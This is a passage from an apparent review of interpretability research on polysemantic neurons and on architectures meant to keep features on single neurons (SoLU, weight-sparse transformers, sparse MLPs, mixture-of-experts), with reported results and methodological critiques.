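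Weighting by effect is the best justified available choice for explaining what a model usually does. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations in image models account for little of a neuron's effect. Despite their apparent conflict, both findings could easily hold if most of a neuron's influence comes from activations that are strong but too common to appear in a short list of top texts. The two percentile ranges together include 6% of all activations, while the 20 strongest of 50,000 texts, which the older automated descriptions used, are only 0.04%.

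Weighting by average effect can be the wrong choice for safety. A job that matters in one conversation in a million gets almost no weight, even if that conversation is the one a researcher most needs to predict. If the recipe response in the table were a response to a jailbreak, 8% would understate its importance.

inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with a labelling study. One percentage from that study would be hard to compare with Cammarata's unless both used the same rules. It would be more useful to have several people label the same poles at several activation thresholds, with narrow and broad definitions of a concept, and to publish the results both with and without weighting by effect. Random directions put through the same procedure would show how much of any agreement comes from the raters' ability to find a theme in almost anything.

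## Training transformers to keep features on single neurons

Researchers can try to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret, instead of examining the neurons of a finished model. Comparing its predictions with those of an ordinary model gives evidence about why features become distributed. If a network predicts worse when each feature has to stay on one neuron, the distributed arrangement was useful, but if it predicts just as well, the arrangement may be an accident of training.

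### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied small networks whose features they knew in advance. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features with one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear readout. About eight features were active at a time. They presented each feature alone, added up each neuron's responses, and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature supplied more than 99.9% of its total.

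Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but their neurons responded to features very differently. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which block interference from other features. If the features' directions have length 1 and eight other features are active, this interference is typically about 0.2. A bias of −0.4 would keep a neuron off in nearly all such cases, but the neuron would also miss weak instances of its own feature.

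Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of about −1. Every neuron was off at first, and a ReLU neuron that is always off can't learn, so they gradually moved the biases toward zero until neurons began to fire. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tested.

The negative start made no visible difference to the loss with 16 to 128 neurons, made it slightly worse with 256 to 512, and made it slightly better with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for a network having too few neurons for its task.

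Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together made a linear adjustment to the output. When features were common, with about 128 active at once, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Adding neurons takes more computation. Removing connections at random to save some of it raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same computation.

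### Polysemantic neurons by chance

A network can also have polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a model that copies its input through a hidden layer, with a penalty on the layer's activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Usually all the weights except the largest shrink to near zero, so the feature ends up on one neuron. If the same neuron starts with the largest weight for both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both.

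With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(2m) collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, and interference pushes at least one feature off the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, as in the toy model with two features and one dimension, so training doesn't separate the features. That leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, and the experiments matched this prediction.

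For example, 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons should produce about 25 polysemantic neurons. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, here one million. However, each pole of these neurons carries a single feature, so counting poles separately would reveal no polysemanticity.

The training data contained only one feature at a time, and a commenter on the post objected that this could fully explain the polysemanticity. Features with opposite signs cancel when both are present, so the commenter predicted much less polysemanticity in data where features occur together. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect should be measured.

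Lecomte and colleagues report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the published version of this work, that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental mixing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that we can't tell from a neuron's unrelated responses whether chance or a shortage of dimensions caused them.

The original post proposes, but doesn't test, a repair that could help distinguish the causes. The repair is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. Duplicating and halving don't change the network's function. If the copies then specialised without reducing the loss, the original mixture was probably an accident. If the loss fell, the network had needed another neuron.

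### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to align features with neurons in language models of up to 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual activation function with one that makes neurons compete, called a softmax linear unit or SoLU. If x is the list of the neurons' weighted sums, the activation of neuron i is

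SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j).

The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have Euclidean length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength.

Models with SoLU performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, they performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

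The LayerNorm may also undo what SoLU does. It rescales each list of activations to a standard size, so it can enlarge a distributed feature that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded.

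To measure interpretability, the researchers compared 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and accepted it if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they accepted about 35% of the neurons from ordinary models and 60% of those from SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, they accepted 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

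These ratings may overstate the improvement because they cover only strong activations, measured before the LayerNorm. Any distributed features that survive as weak activations would go unnoticed. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying the measure is probably a poor guide to designing monosemantic models.

Performance fell when SoLU suppressed distributed features and recovered when an added LayerNorm allowed them to return, which is moderate evidence that these features are useful. But the researchers added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could explain part of the recovery.

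### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between units by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

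In a transformer whose weights are mostly zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many of them. This limit also gives the residual stream a preferred set of coordinates, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with all other units fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training text. Removing these smaller circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

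The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model did so, and similarly capable dense models made the same kind of mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is.

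For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Part of this difference comes from hardware, because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The extra computation therefore overestimates how much a network benefits from distributing its features.

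Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still reports this limit. Some features in their models remained spread over several units that also had other functions, perhaps because a small amount of superposition is useful or because the models were still too narrow.

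Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in these models have a describable purpose. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for the places in the text where the removal mattered. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage on new text, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

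| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass, but about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed.

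### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Training an interpretable model from scratch doesn't show how the models people already use work. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalized inaccurate translations, as well as poor predictions when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

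The researchers then changed a single interpretable unit in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Changing the unit for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They also changed a unit that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which end in a colon, from "return True". This made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

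These are only two hand-picked units, and successful steering doesn't show that the dense model computes the feature the same way. Researchers could test that by removing the matching circuit from both models and checking whether the models fail on the same inputs.

### More neurons, fewer of them active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer keeps only the eight strongest of its 8,192 neurons at each token. A language model described 100 neurons and used each description to judge whether the neuron was active in new passages. Random guessing would score 0.5.

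| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone helped little, so most of the improvement came from the limit. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the smaller dense model's loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to

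M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the layer's width and K the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

They also trained a narrower dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the narrower layer combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This is direct evidence that compressing a layer can produce polysemantic neurons, although modeling children's stories takes far fewer features than modeling the text that large models learn from.

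### Gated neurons and experts

Developers adopted gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts models to improve performance, but both designs could also affect how features align with neurons.

Gating gives each neuron two poles instead of one, but also three weight vectors instead of two. With the same number of weights, a gated layer therefore has two thirds as many neurons as an ungated layer but a third more poles, each of which could represent a separate feature.

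The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B show that an ordinary gated model can have useful neurons without special training. The study didn't compare gated with ungated models, so it doesn't show that gating is the reason. Studies of older, ungated models such as GPT-2 XL used weaker tools, so comparing results across studies wouldn't isolate the effect of gating either. A fair test would train both designs on the same text with the same number of weights, then describe the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron separately.

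Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones more directly in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They divided the toy model of superposition into experts without changing the total number of weights. Features in different experts can't interfere, and models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but the gap nearly closed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little. The hidden layers in their model have no nonlinearity, so the results don't show whether features align with neurons.

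In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) probed 12 language models for 58 concepts. Single neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models often detected a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did worse. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, also did better than a dense OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, so total size can't explain the result.

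However, the method favours experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and routing alone can make neurons look selective. They also reported the best expert for each concept, which gave the mixture-of-experts models many more chances to score well by luck. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept. If a model uses 6% of its experts for each token, an average expert receives about 300 of these, of which only about 75 remain for the final test.

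As with other probes, the results are better evidence that experts contain neurons useful for detecting these concepts than that those neurons are monosemantic.

### When distributing features is useful

Jermyn and colleagues' networks with more neurons than features are the clearest case of better legibility without a higher loss than their polysemantic counterparts. SoLU without the LayerNorm is the clearest case of worse performance, because the models predicted less well at the same size. SoLU with the LayerNorm avoided this drop, but perhaps only by hiding distributed features.

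The weight-sparse models and the wide, sparse MLPs match the loss of dense models by using more computation or more neurons. This proves that a model can be easier to interpret and equally capable, but not that a dense model of ordinary size could align its features with neurons without performing worse. Alignment reduces performance when model size is fixed, which suggests that some of the dense model's mixing of features within neurons is useful.

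Two models with equal loss can compute different functions. Gao and colleagues compared errors on individual tokens as well as average loss. The tokens that were hard for a sparse model were mostly also hard for a dense one, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can both do badly on a token and still make different predictions.
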